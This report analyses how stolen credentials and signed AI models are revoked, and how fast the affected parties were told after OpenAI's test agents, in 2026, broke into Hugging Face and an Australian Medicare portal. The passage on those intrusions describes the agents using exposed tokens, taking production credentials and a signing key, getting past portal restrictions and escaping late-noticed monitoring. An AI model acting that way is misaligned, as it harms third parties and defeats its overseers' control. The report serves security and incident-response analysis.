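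1. The signing tool computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files as they were.
4. Before loading the model, a verifier checks the signature and whether it trusts the signer. It then hashes its own copy of the files and compares the results with the manifest.

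Hashing each file separately lets a computer process several at once and lets users check only the files they need. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking the files right after the download and again just before loading the model into memory, because someone could alter them in between. A valid signature is evidence that the files are the ones the signer published, not that the model is safe or accurate.

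### Who signs models and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalog, since March 2025. It also uses the format to sign skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. The site automatically signed each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account, and showed visitors that the signature was valid.

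Checking signatures is less advanced than signing. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models compares downloaded files with expected checksums automatically. But to check the signature, a user must find the right version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command by hand.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) finds that checking also remains manual in systems that run models for many users. One tool, included in a Red Hat signing product, adds a signature check to the servers that an operator labels. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. Under the strict setting, a server would not start if the signature was wrong. It would also not start if the signature was missing, because an attacker who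 controls the storage can delete it. The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared.

Speed is a weak reason to skip the check. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, took 37 minutes. Hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing them afterward added about 20 minutes. The test used a single machine and didn't include the time needed to check the signature itself, which doesn't depend on the model's size.

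### What revocation means for each signing option

OMS lets a signer use a bare key pair, a certificate or Sigstore.

With a bare key pair, the signer keeps the private key and gives users the matching public key. No issuer vouches for the pair, and the key has no built-in expiry date. If a thief copies the private key, the signer has to persuade every user to stop trusting the public key, and may not know who the users are. A user who misses the announcement will keep accepting the thief's signatures. The signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1* can work with hardware devices that hold the private key. A thief who breaks into the signer's computer might then be able to use the key for a while, but would find it much harder to copy.

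A certificate authority can revoke an organization's certificate by adding it to a list of revoked certificates. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) points out that revocation doesn't change the certificate itself. As with websites, it therefore has no effect on a verifier that never checks the list. NVIDIA's instructions have users download its certificate and run the verification command, with no separate step for checking revocation. If NVIDIA replaced the certificate on its website after a theft, users who downloaded the new one would reject everything signed under the old one, including genuine models. Users with a saved copy of the old certificate would still accept both genuine and forged models.

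Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login account, and records each signature in a public log. The certificate lasts roughly ten minutes, according to Evertrust, which sells certificate management software. By the time anyone discovers a problem, the certificate has already expired, so there is none to revoke.

A Sigstore signature remains valid after its ten-minute certificate expires, because the log shows that the signer made it before then. Anything a thief signs with a stolen account therefore remains valid after the owner recovers the account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that the service does not handle account compromise. It recommends two-factor login and leaves blocking the thief to the login provider.

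| Signing option | What a thief needs | What the owner can do | How a verifier learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The private key | Withdraw the public key | From the owner's announcement |
| Organization certificate | The private key | Have the certificate authority revoke the certificate | From the authority's list, if the verifier checks it |
| Sigstore | The signer's login account | Recover the account and identify the forged signatures | From a change to the verifier's own rules |

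Neither CoSAI nor Kliukovkin describes a theft of a model-signing key. CoSAI's example of a leaked signing key is the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which involved ordinary software. The example is doubtful because the intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' build process, and the company then signed it. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that model-signing keys are secure, because few publishers signed models before 2025 and a thief has little use for a signing key where nobody checks signatures.

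### Transparency logs

Sigstore's public log is a transparency log, which anyone can read and the operator can only add to. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the entire log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had saved an earlier one could detect the change.

Sigstore keeps one log for certificates and another for signatures. A verifier should refuse a signature that doesn't appear in the logs, so a thief can't use a stolen account without leaving a public record. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that this record also helps expose a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name.

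The log helps only if someone checks it. Sigstore offers a free program that watches the log for a chosen email address or automated workflow, but each signer has to set it up. If a thief signs a model at 2 a.m. and the program checks hourly, the owner could learn of the forgery by 3 a.m. Without monitoring, the owner might not find out until a user reports strange behavior. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so independent monitors need to compare what they see.

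### Revoking artifacts instead of keys

Sigstore's developers advise revoking artifacts, not keys. An artifact is the thing that someone signed, such as a model or a program. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* gives an example in which an attacker takes over a developer's account and uses it to sign a malicious program. The company then responds in several steps:

1. It removes the account from its list of accepted signers, so its servers refuse anything signed only by that account.
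2. It replaces any copies of the malicious program that are already running.
3. It searches the log for everything the account signed and works out when the attack began.

Once the developer has recovered the account, the company can accept it again, but still needs to add the malicious program's hash to a blocklist. Otherwise, an attacker could later trick the company into running the program, because its signature is still valid.

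Blocking individual hashes stops forged models without invalidating genuine ones. If an account has signed 40 genuine models and a thief has used it to sign two more, adding the two forgeries' hashes to the blocklist leaves the other 40 usable, whereas revoking a key would invalidate all 42.

The method works much better with Sigstore than with a bare key. A thief who has lost access to an account can't make new signatures with it, and the log lists all the old ones. But someone who has copied a bare key can keep signing indefinitely. Changing a single weight in a blocked model produces a new hash, and the thief can sign the new version within minutes, so the owner has to retire the key as well.

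Sigstore leaves each verifying organization to decide which accounts may sign which models, which login providers to trust, and how to handle revocation. Kliukovkin points out that if a verifier accepts any model from a trusted signer, an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model by the same signer, and the signature will still pass. The verifier can prevent some of these substitutions by also specifying the expected name and version.

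A company that starts all its models through one system, as in the Sigstore example, can update these rules in one place. But if a model has 100,000 independent users, each of them would have to learn of the forgery and block it.

### Trusted timestamps

Trusted timestamps, described earlier for apps, are another way to separate genuine signatures from forged ones. An independent service called a timestamp authority issues them. Anyone can run one, according to Sigstore, so the verifier has to choose which authorities to trust.

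The timestamp should cover the signature and not just the model, which Sigstore calls countersigning. Suppose a company gets a timestamp for an experimental model on day 5 but decides not to sign the model because it is unsafe. A thief steals the signing key on day 10 and signs the model on day 15. The timestamp shows that the model existed on day 5, and a careless verifier could conclude that the signature is just as old. A timestamp on the signature would show day 15, which is after the theft.

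Sigstore depends on accurate times because a verifier must confirm that the signature was made during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. Sigstore originally took the time from the log, so an intruder who controlled the log server could have changed the recorded time and made a signature with an expired certificate appear valid. With the newer version of the log, the signer's software gets the time from a separate authority, according to Sigstore. An intruder would need to compromise that authority too.

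### A key stolen on day 10 and revoked on day 40

In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a post on a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) proposes that a revocation notice include the time of the compromise. Verifiers need this time to apply the cutoff rule described earlier for apps. They would also tell users that the key was later stolen, and genuine releases signed after the theft would need new signatures.

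Suppose a company uses a bare key to sign model A on day 5 and model B on day 20. A thief copies the key on day 10. On day 25, the thief sets the computer's clock back to day 5 and signs a malicious model, M. The company discovers the theft on day 40, works out from its records that it happened on day 10, and announces this.

| Model | Without trusted timestamps | With trusted timestamps |
|---|---|---|
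| A, genuine, signed on day 5 | Refuse, because the signature could be a forgery | Accept |
| B, genuine, signed on day 20 | Refuse | Refuse until the company signs it again |
| M, forged on day 25 but dated day 5 | Refuse | Refuse, because the thief cannot get a timestamp from before day 10 |

Only model A can still be accepted on the basis of its timestamp. Model B is genuine, but its timestamp falls in the period when the thief could also have obtained one. Before the announcement, from day 25 to day 40, timestamps provided no protection, and a verifier would have accepted M even with an accurate one because it had not yet received notice to reject the key.

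The company can keep using A and B if it signs them with a new key. Before signing, it should compare the files with hashes it recorded elsewhere, because the thief may have altered the stored models as well as copying the key.

A user who downloaded and verified model A on day 7, and kept a record of its hash, can tell without the company's help that the signature existed before the theft. That record is useful only to people who trust the user's records, so an independent authority is more practical.

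If the theft could have happened as early as day 3, the company would have to sign model A again too. With Sigstore, the thief would instead have stolen a login account, and the company could look up all three signatures in the log, confirm A and B against its release records, and block only M. B would then not need a new signature.

### How The Update Framework replaces a key

After someone steals a signing key, users need to learn which new key to trust. The owner can't safely announce it in a message signed with the old key, because the thief could use that key to announce a different replacement. The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software securely, solves this by requiring several people to approve a change of keys.

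Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys for its own services. Five people from different organizations each hold a root key, which they keep offline, and any three can approve a change. They would replace a stolen service key as follows:

1. The keyholders prepare a new version of the list of trusted keys, with the stolen key removed and a new one added.
2. At least three of them sign it.
3. A verifier downloads the list and checks the signatures against the root keys it already trusts. It also checks that the version number is higher than that of its current list.
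4. The verifier switches to the new key and stops accepting new signatures from the old one.

The keyholders can also record when the theft happened, so that verifiers keep accepting earlier signatures. If someone steals one of the root keys, the remaining holders can replace that too, but the new list needs enough signatures from both the old group of keys and the new one.

The benefit of a threshold is easy to calculate if the thefts are independent. Suppose each root key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least three of the five is:

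*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%*

A single key would have a 5% chance, about 43 times as high. Real thefts may not be independent, since one flaw in a device that all five people use could expose every key. Spreading the keys among organizations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A thief might also stop a victim from downloading the new list. TUF therefore gives each list an expiry date, and a verifier that can't obtain a newer list by then detects a problem. With a seven-day expiry, the thief can exploit an old list for at most seven days. A shorter expiry has the same drawbacks as it does for credentials.

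Organizations that run their own version of Sigstore can use TUF in the same way. Petrov (2026) explains that copying the trusted keys and settings to every system by hand is inconvenient, especially since they will change later. But TUF protects only the keys that its operator lists. Sigstore's own list doesn't show when someone has stolen a model publisher's account or bare key. A publisher that wants this protection for its model-signing keys would have to distribute them through TUF too.

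### Models already in memory and copies kept offline

A running model has already passed its check. In Kliukovkin's proposed design for KServe, the server verifies the files once, before it starts the model. If only the model program restarts, it reuses the stored files without checking them again. So a user's server that loaded model M on day 25 would still be running it after the company's announcement on day 40, unless someone stopped it.

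Replacing a large model can take longer than revoking an API key. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server that downloaded 140 gigabytes of files for the first time took about 39 minutes to make its first prediction, or 76 minutes when the files were packaged as a container image, the format server clusters use for programs. An operator who suspects a forgery should therefore stop the old model first and accept the outage.

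A container restarted in about 12 seconds if the server had already stored its image. This speed helps an operator return to an earlier, trusted model, but a revoked model would restart just as quickly if the operator had not updated the rules.

More frequent checking could catch tampering with stored files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a case in which an intern sabotaged models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The paper's system checks a model as it loads into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs it. The system was up to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method used for comparison, which makes checking at every load more practical.

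Revoking a model does not change its files, so hashing them again does not reveal the revocation. The operator's system has to check new revocation information. It could save the model's hash when it loads the files, then look for that hash in an updated blocklist every minute. This would take almost no computing power, and the system could stop a blocked model automatically.

An offline computer can't receive new revocations. A participant in a discussion of *PEP 761*, a proposal about signatures for the Python programming language, notes that this is true of every signing method. An expiry date can limit how long an offline verifier relies on old information, but a laptop's owner can skip the check and run the model anyway, because the weights work just as well without a valid signature.

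### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

Many people run modified copies of a developer's signed model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller computer, and fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular task. Both change the files, so their hashes no longer match the original manifest or a blocklist entry for the original. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes such a copy add a new signature, but revoking the original signature doesn't affect the new one.

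It can also be hard to prove which original a copy came from. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For the 198 that actually contained GGUF weights, they checked whether the publisher had recorded enough information for someone else to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file.

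None had. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but the publishers had not recorded build details for the quantization software, such as the compiler and processor type. The GGUF format has no field for these details. They matter because computers can round numbers slightly differently, which can change the stored weights.

Some of these files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, and only one matched when they used the information on the models' description pages. Seven matched exactly on one type of processor once they supplied the missing compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model. Someone willing to try likely settings could therefore verify at least three of the 198 representative files. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's calibration data from the same text the publisher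 had used, however, 141 of the quantized model's 335 parts came out different.

An approximate match is not a safe substitute for an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that ordinary differences between computers could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and that a more targeted change escaped their statistical test. A signature from the person who quantized the model doesn't prove that the file is a faithful copy either, because a dishonest person can sign a file with a hidden backdoor.

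The study covers popular quantized models, so it doesn't measure how often people could trace fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned models are probably harder to verify by repeating the process that made them, since the verifier would need the training data and have to repeat the training exactly.

Signed records of a model's ancestry could let a verifier refuse a quantized model whose parent's hash is on a blocklist. CoSAI recommends linking each new signature to those of the models it came from, and a draft by Sharif, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signed records that run from training through quantization to the model's answers. This check relies on publishers being honest, because they could name a different parent or leave the record out.

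The revocation notice would also need to distinguish a bad model from a stolen key. In the earlier example, a quantized copy of model A is as trustworthy as it was before the theft if the copy's maker was honest, but a quantized copy of model M is dangerous whoever signed it. A notice that named only the stolen key would give a verifier no reason to treat the two copies differently.

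## How quickly those affected were told in the OpenAI agent intrusions

The company that first learns of a stolen credential often can't cancel it, so it has to tell someone who can. OpenAI was in this position in 2026, after agents in its internal tests broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI had not intended the intrusions, and it discovered them late. It contacted Hugging Face the same day it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. The Australian government learned of an intrusion into a health statistics portal 84 days after it happened.

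### Four and a half days at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic summary, which covers about 17,600 actions, including preparations on other companies' systems. They took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests.

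Based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), about two-thirds of the actions fell on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the intrusion, but nobody gave them high enough priority or linked them to each other soon enough. The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and had begun replacing others as a precaution. It recommended that users rotate their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. Hugging Face knew by then that an AI agent system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was.

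OpenAI had missed several chances to find out sooner, as the news site Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 26 May agents found publicly exposed tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June on-call staff investigated another alert and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. The responders revoked the agents' credentials, and testing resumed two days later.

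OpenAI has no evidence that the activity in May was connected to the July breach. But if OpenAI had looked more closely at that activity, it might have warned Hugging Face six weeks before the breach that OpenAI's agents were collecting and using other people's tokens.

### When each party could first have revoked

The table shows when agents obtained each credential and the earliest known time when someone who could revoke it had reason to act. All times are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report, except those of Hugging Face's response.

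| Credential | Agents obtained it | First reason to act | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of 14 Hugging Face users | 10 July, 09:41 | 16 July, when Hugging Face published its notice | About 6 days |
| Hugging Face's own production credentials | 11 July, 04:38 | By 13 July, 14:14, through Hugging Face's own detection | Up to 2 days 10 hours |
| A storage account at another company | 9 July, 18:14 | 20 July, when OpenAI identified the account | At least 10 days |
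| The signing key of an internal OpenAI server | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 July, 12:03, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert | 6 days 3 hours |

The 14 users could have revoked their tokens at any time, but they probably didn't know that the tokens were public. The 16 July notice contained the same advice for every user, so these 14 could not tell from it that they had a particular reason to hurry. Hugging Face could have acted without any warning from OpenAI, because it had issued the tokens and they were in a public dataset on its own site.

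Hugging Face could revoke its own production credentials as soon as it noticed the theft. But on 12 July the agents also took dozens of API keys that other companies had issued to Hugging Face. Someone had to identify each key and cancel it with its issuer, as with the keys that customers had pasted into Drift.

The storage account belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents found the account's credential in a public archive of pasted text and began using it 45 minutes later. The agents kept stolen credentials and other files in the account until 13 July. Hugging Face found the same account in its own investigation, so it may have been able to warn Organization 1 before OpenAI did. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has published when anyone told the account's owner.

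On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said its agents had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would continue notifying the services' owners directly, which suggests that it had not finished notifying them 15 days after the intrusion ended. Telling the service first makes sense because it can cancel a customer's credential itself, but the customer still needs to know what the agents read.

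OpenAI was also slow to protect itself. The stolen signing key let agents create new administrator tokens at any time, so revoking individual tokens would not have kept them out. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind. That material would have been useless if OpenAI had already replaced the key.

### A revocation request that identified the attacker

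OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to its report, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. At the time, each company held part of the evidence, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. It also recognized the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

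A stolen credential can help two organizations discover that they are investigating the same incident. If Hugging Face had given its customers a safe way to check whether a credential was on its list of stolen ones, OpenAI might have made the connection on 17 July. But OpenAI would have needed a reason to search its agents' files, and it apparently had none until the alert on the 19th. Making the connection three days earlier would not have helped Hugging Face much, since it had already stopped the intrusion. It could have helped the owner of the storage account, and OpenAI might have replaced its signing key before agents used it again.

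### Eighty-four days at the Medicare portal

As far as anyone knows, the Australian case involved no stolen credential, so there was none to revoke. The case shows how long a warning can take when the company that discovers an intrusion has no routine for telling the victim.

OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) the agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and read files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

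- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
- At 2:12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's security staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
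- On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, and at 6 p.m. the agency took the portal offline.

The portal therefore stayed exposed for about 88 days after the agent's visit. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days (61%) to discover the visit, then at least 29 more (33%) to send its email. Services Australia's response took the remaining 6%, even with a weekend and a period when the message was unread.

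ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a company reviewing billions of runs will find many that look suspicious but are harmless. But the agency confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email, even though it had to work without OpenAI's records. OpenAI's month of validation therefore gave the agency little that it could not have established itself.

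OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. That suggests the delay did less harm than it might have, but OpenAI reached this finding only after its review, and a more harmful intruder could have used the flaw at any time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

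At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

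OpenCode gave notice much faster, emailing its customers the day after its breach. Its task was easier, though, because it knew which customers' keys it had been storing and already had their email addresses.

### What the law requires

At least six sets of rules in the European Union and the United States require some companies to report certain security incidents quickly. The rules differ in who must report and in what triggers the deadline.

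| Law | Who must tell whom | What starts the clock | Time limit | Must anyone tell the credential's issuer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | The organization responsible for personal data tells a data protection authority and, if the risk is high, the people affected | It becomes aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours for the authority where feasible; "without undue delay" for the people | No |
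| EU NIS2 directive, Article 23 | Companies in listed sectors tell a national authority or incident response team and, where appropriate, their customers | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for a final report | Only if the issuer is an affected customer |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The maker of a digital product tells a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and also informs affected users | The maker becomes aware of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice | Only if the issuer is an affected user |
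| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The provider learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A listed company tells investors in a public filing | The company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days | No, though the issuer can read the filing |
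| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | The developer of a frontier model tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No |

None of the six generally requires anyone to tell the issuer of a stolen credential. Most were written for a company reporting a breach of its own systems, data or products, whereas OpenAI had to report what its agents had done to someone else's. Under the GDPR, for example, Hugging Face rather than OpenAI would normally have to report a leak of Hugging Face users' personal data. Suppliers that process personal data for a customer have a separate duty to tell that customer without undue delay. That duty would have helped Drift's customers more than Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer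 in this matter.

The two AI laws are aimed at developers like OpenAI, but their definitions leave it unclear whether they cover either intrusion. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the Hugging Face agents' behavior qualifies is arguable, and the Medicare case looks even less serious. The AI Act's duty concerns serious incidents such as grave harm to health, property or critical infrastructure. The Act's separate 15-day limit, in Article 73, applies to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, and neither intrusion appears to have involved one.

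The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. The US securities rule applies to companies with publicly traded securities, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had any in July. Whether NIS2 covers an AI company depends on the services it provides and on national law.

If all these duties had applied to OpenAI, and California's 15-day limit had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California, which might not have known whom to contact in Canberra.

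### Whether any deadline is short enough

The agents moved faster than the shortest general deadline in the table, which is 24 hours. They found the 14 users' tokens at 09:41 on 10 July and had Hugging Face's production credentials less than 19 hours later. If OpenAI had noticed this immediately and taken the full 24 hours to send a warning, the warning would have arrived about five hours too late.

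At the average pace of the intrusion, the agents would have completed about 3,900 actions in 24 hours, 11,800 in 72 hours and 19,600 in five days. The five-day figure is more than the total for the entire intrusion. These figures are only a rough guide to potential harm, because many actions were harmless searches, while a single action exposed the first production credentials.

The deadlines are weaker still because they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it, and the securities rule's deadline starts even later. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach until a week after the breach ended. With the same monitoring, even a duty to report within one minute would have prevented none of the misuse at Hugging Face.

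Deadlines can still prevent later misuse. Under a 24-hour rule requiring notice to the victim, OpenAI would have warned Services Australia by about 13 August, four weeks before the actual email, and the portal would probably have gone offline in August. Many leaked keys still work after years, which suggests that long exposures like this one are common. A deadline of a few days is quick enough to shorten them.

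### A warning to the issuer before the report

A report to a regulator has to explain what happened, who was affected and what the company is doing about it. An issuer needs much less to cancel a credential. A program could send it a short, standard message as soon as the theft comes to light, containing:

- the credential itself, or a hash that the issuer can match against its own records
- where and when the sender found it
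- whether anyone has used it
- a contact who can answer questions

The detailed report could follow days later. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act already require an early warning before the full report, although the warning goes to public authorities. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to inform users in a machine-readable format "where appropriate". The OpenID Foundation's notices and GitHub's alerts to key issuers show that companies can build the technical parts of a warning system.

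In July, such a warning would have required a monitor that detected the tokens. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, made knowing what to look for, but it gives some idea of how fast a warning could be. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. If the warning had gone out at the end of that hour, Hugging Face would have had almost 18 hours to cancel the 14 tokens.

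This might not have stopped the agents. They had found six other tokens in May and could have looked for more, or perhaps opened accounts of their own. Knowing that something inside OpenAI was collecting Hugging Face tokens might have helped more, because Hugging Face could then have taken its own alerts more seriously that weekend.

### False alarms and malicious reports

Automatic warnings could easily be wrong, because agents legitimately use credentials all day. Suppose a company runs one million agent tasks a day, each with a credential that its owner supplied, and a monitor wrongly reports one in 10,000 as stolen. The monitor would send 100 false warnings a day. If agents also picked up five stolen credentials a day, more than 95% of the warnings would be false. If issuers revoked a credential after every warning, they would cut off 100 legitimate users daily.

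The company can avoid most of these errors by keeping a list of the credentials it gave each agent and reporting only those not on the list. It could also start with credentials that agents find in public places, like the 14 tokens. A warning about one of these is useful even if the agent never misused it, since anyone else could have found it too. If an agent found a credential somewhere private, the issuer could limit its use and contact the owner before revoking it.

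Issuers should not cancel a key just because someone reports it if that type of key is meant for public use, such as the Google keys in web pages with maps. Any visitor can copy such a key, so a competitor could report it and take the map offline in a minute, even if the issuer required the key itself as proof. This exception should not cover public keys that have gained access to something private, as Google's did with Gemini.

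Other malicious reports are easier to handle. An issuer can look up reported keys to reject invented ones, and limit how many reports each sender may submit. A thief could submit stolen keys to find out which ones work, but would risk having every working key revoked. The issuer should still give the same reply to every report, and accept reports only through a secure channel, since thieves may try to intercept messages containing live keys.

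The Medicare inbox shows the advantage of a warning that a computer can check. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A person had to read OpenAI's email and judge whether it was genuine. An issuer's program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a reported credential is real and still valid, without having to trust the sender.

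OpenAI's email described a server flaw that no simple lookup could confirm, so an automatic warning to an issuer would not have helped Services Australia. The agency needed a direct call to its round-the-clock security team, even if OpenAI was still unsure. A company may hesitate to warn others this early if it fears that a court will treat the warning as an admission, or if notice changes who pays for later misuse. Lawmakers could reduce the fear of admission by providing that a good-faith warning is not an admission of fault.

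The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome this, and Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Even one day is too long when a compromised credential still works, so a new Australian law could require companies to first tell whoever can cut off the access, then report to the regulator once the facts are clearer.

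## Who pays for use of a stolen key

In March 2026 a thief stole an API key from the AI evaluation organization METR and used it for about three weeks. In a security update that August, METR (2026) valued the model credits the thief used at about $600,000. Cancelling the key stopped the theft but left open who should pay for the credits already used. Under the provider's terms, most customers must pay for use of their stolen keys, and a refund depends on the provider's goodwill.

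### A theft that looked like normal work

The key was on a researcher's personal cloud server, along with some AI agents and an app for managing them. The researcher had built the app largely by prompting an AI, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. METR suspects the thief found the app's site in the public logs of website certificates, which attackers can use to find new sites to probe. The thief prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key, then added a login key to the server to keep access. Cancelling only the API key would have left the thief a way back in. METR shut down the server and replaced every credential on it.

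METR's evaluations use large numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that providers count and charge for, so heavy traffic did not stand out. Staff were also used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, because they often test unreleased models. METR's internal dashboard did not show all of its users when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit.

METR also received no bill that could have revealed the theft. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no spending budget for the thief to exceed. At the time, METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

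A limit would have made a large difference. Spread evenly over 21 days, the theft cost about $28,600 a day:

*$600,000 ÷ 21 ≈ $28,600*

With a cap of $2,000 a day, the thief could have used at most:

*$2,000 × 21 = $42,000*

That is 93% less. The saving might have been larger, because at the thief's average pace the day's allowance would have run out in about an hour and 40 minutes. Any METR work that shared the allowance would have stopped, and someone would probably have asked why. But a large evaluation can legitimately cost more than $2,000 in a day, so METR would have had to raise the cap for busy periods, and a thief could have used the higher limit too.

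Infosecurity Magazine points out that the $600,000 is the commercial value of the credits, not a direct financial loss. METR lost credits it might have used for research, unless the developer replaced them, and had to pay for an investigation. The developer supplied the computing. If that cost a hypothetical 40% of the list price, the developer spent about $240,000 serving the thief. It may also have lost sales if it had to turn away paying customers while its machines were busy.

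### What paying customers got back

A paying customer whose key is stolen is billed the list price for its use. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a customer named Danan whose credit card Google charged $10,138, almost entirely for AI-generated video and images, services he had never used. He said he had published the key as a Google Maps key, on Google's advice, and had spending caps in place. Google billed him another $5,000 during the five minutes he spent looking for the source of the charges.

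Google first refused Danan a refund, saying it had found no evidence of fraud, but later reimbursed him. The refusal shows how hard it can be for a customer to prove theft. The provider sees a valid key and a request it fulfilled, so the best evidence that someone else made the request may be that the customer had never bought anything like it before.

The victims of the $82,314 theft mentioned earlier were a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Google told them that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and at the time of the article it had not offered to reduce the bill. The developers feared that paying even a third of it could bankrupt them. One argued that a jump of this size within 48 hours was "obvious abuse" and that Google should have stopped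 it automatically.

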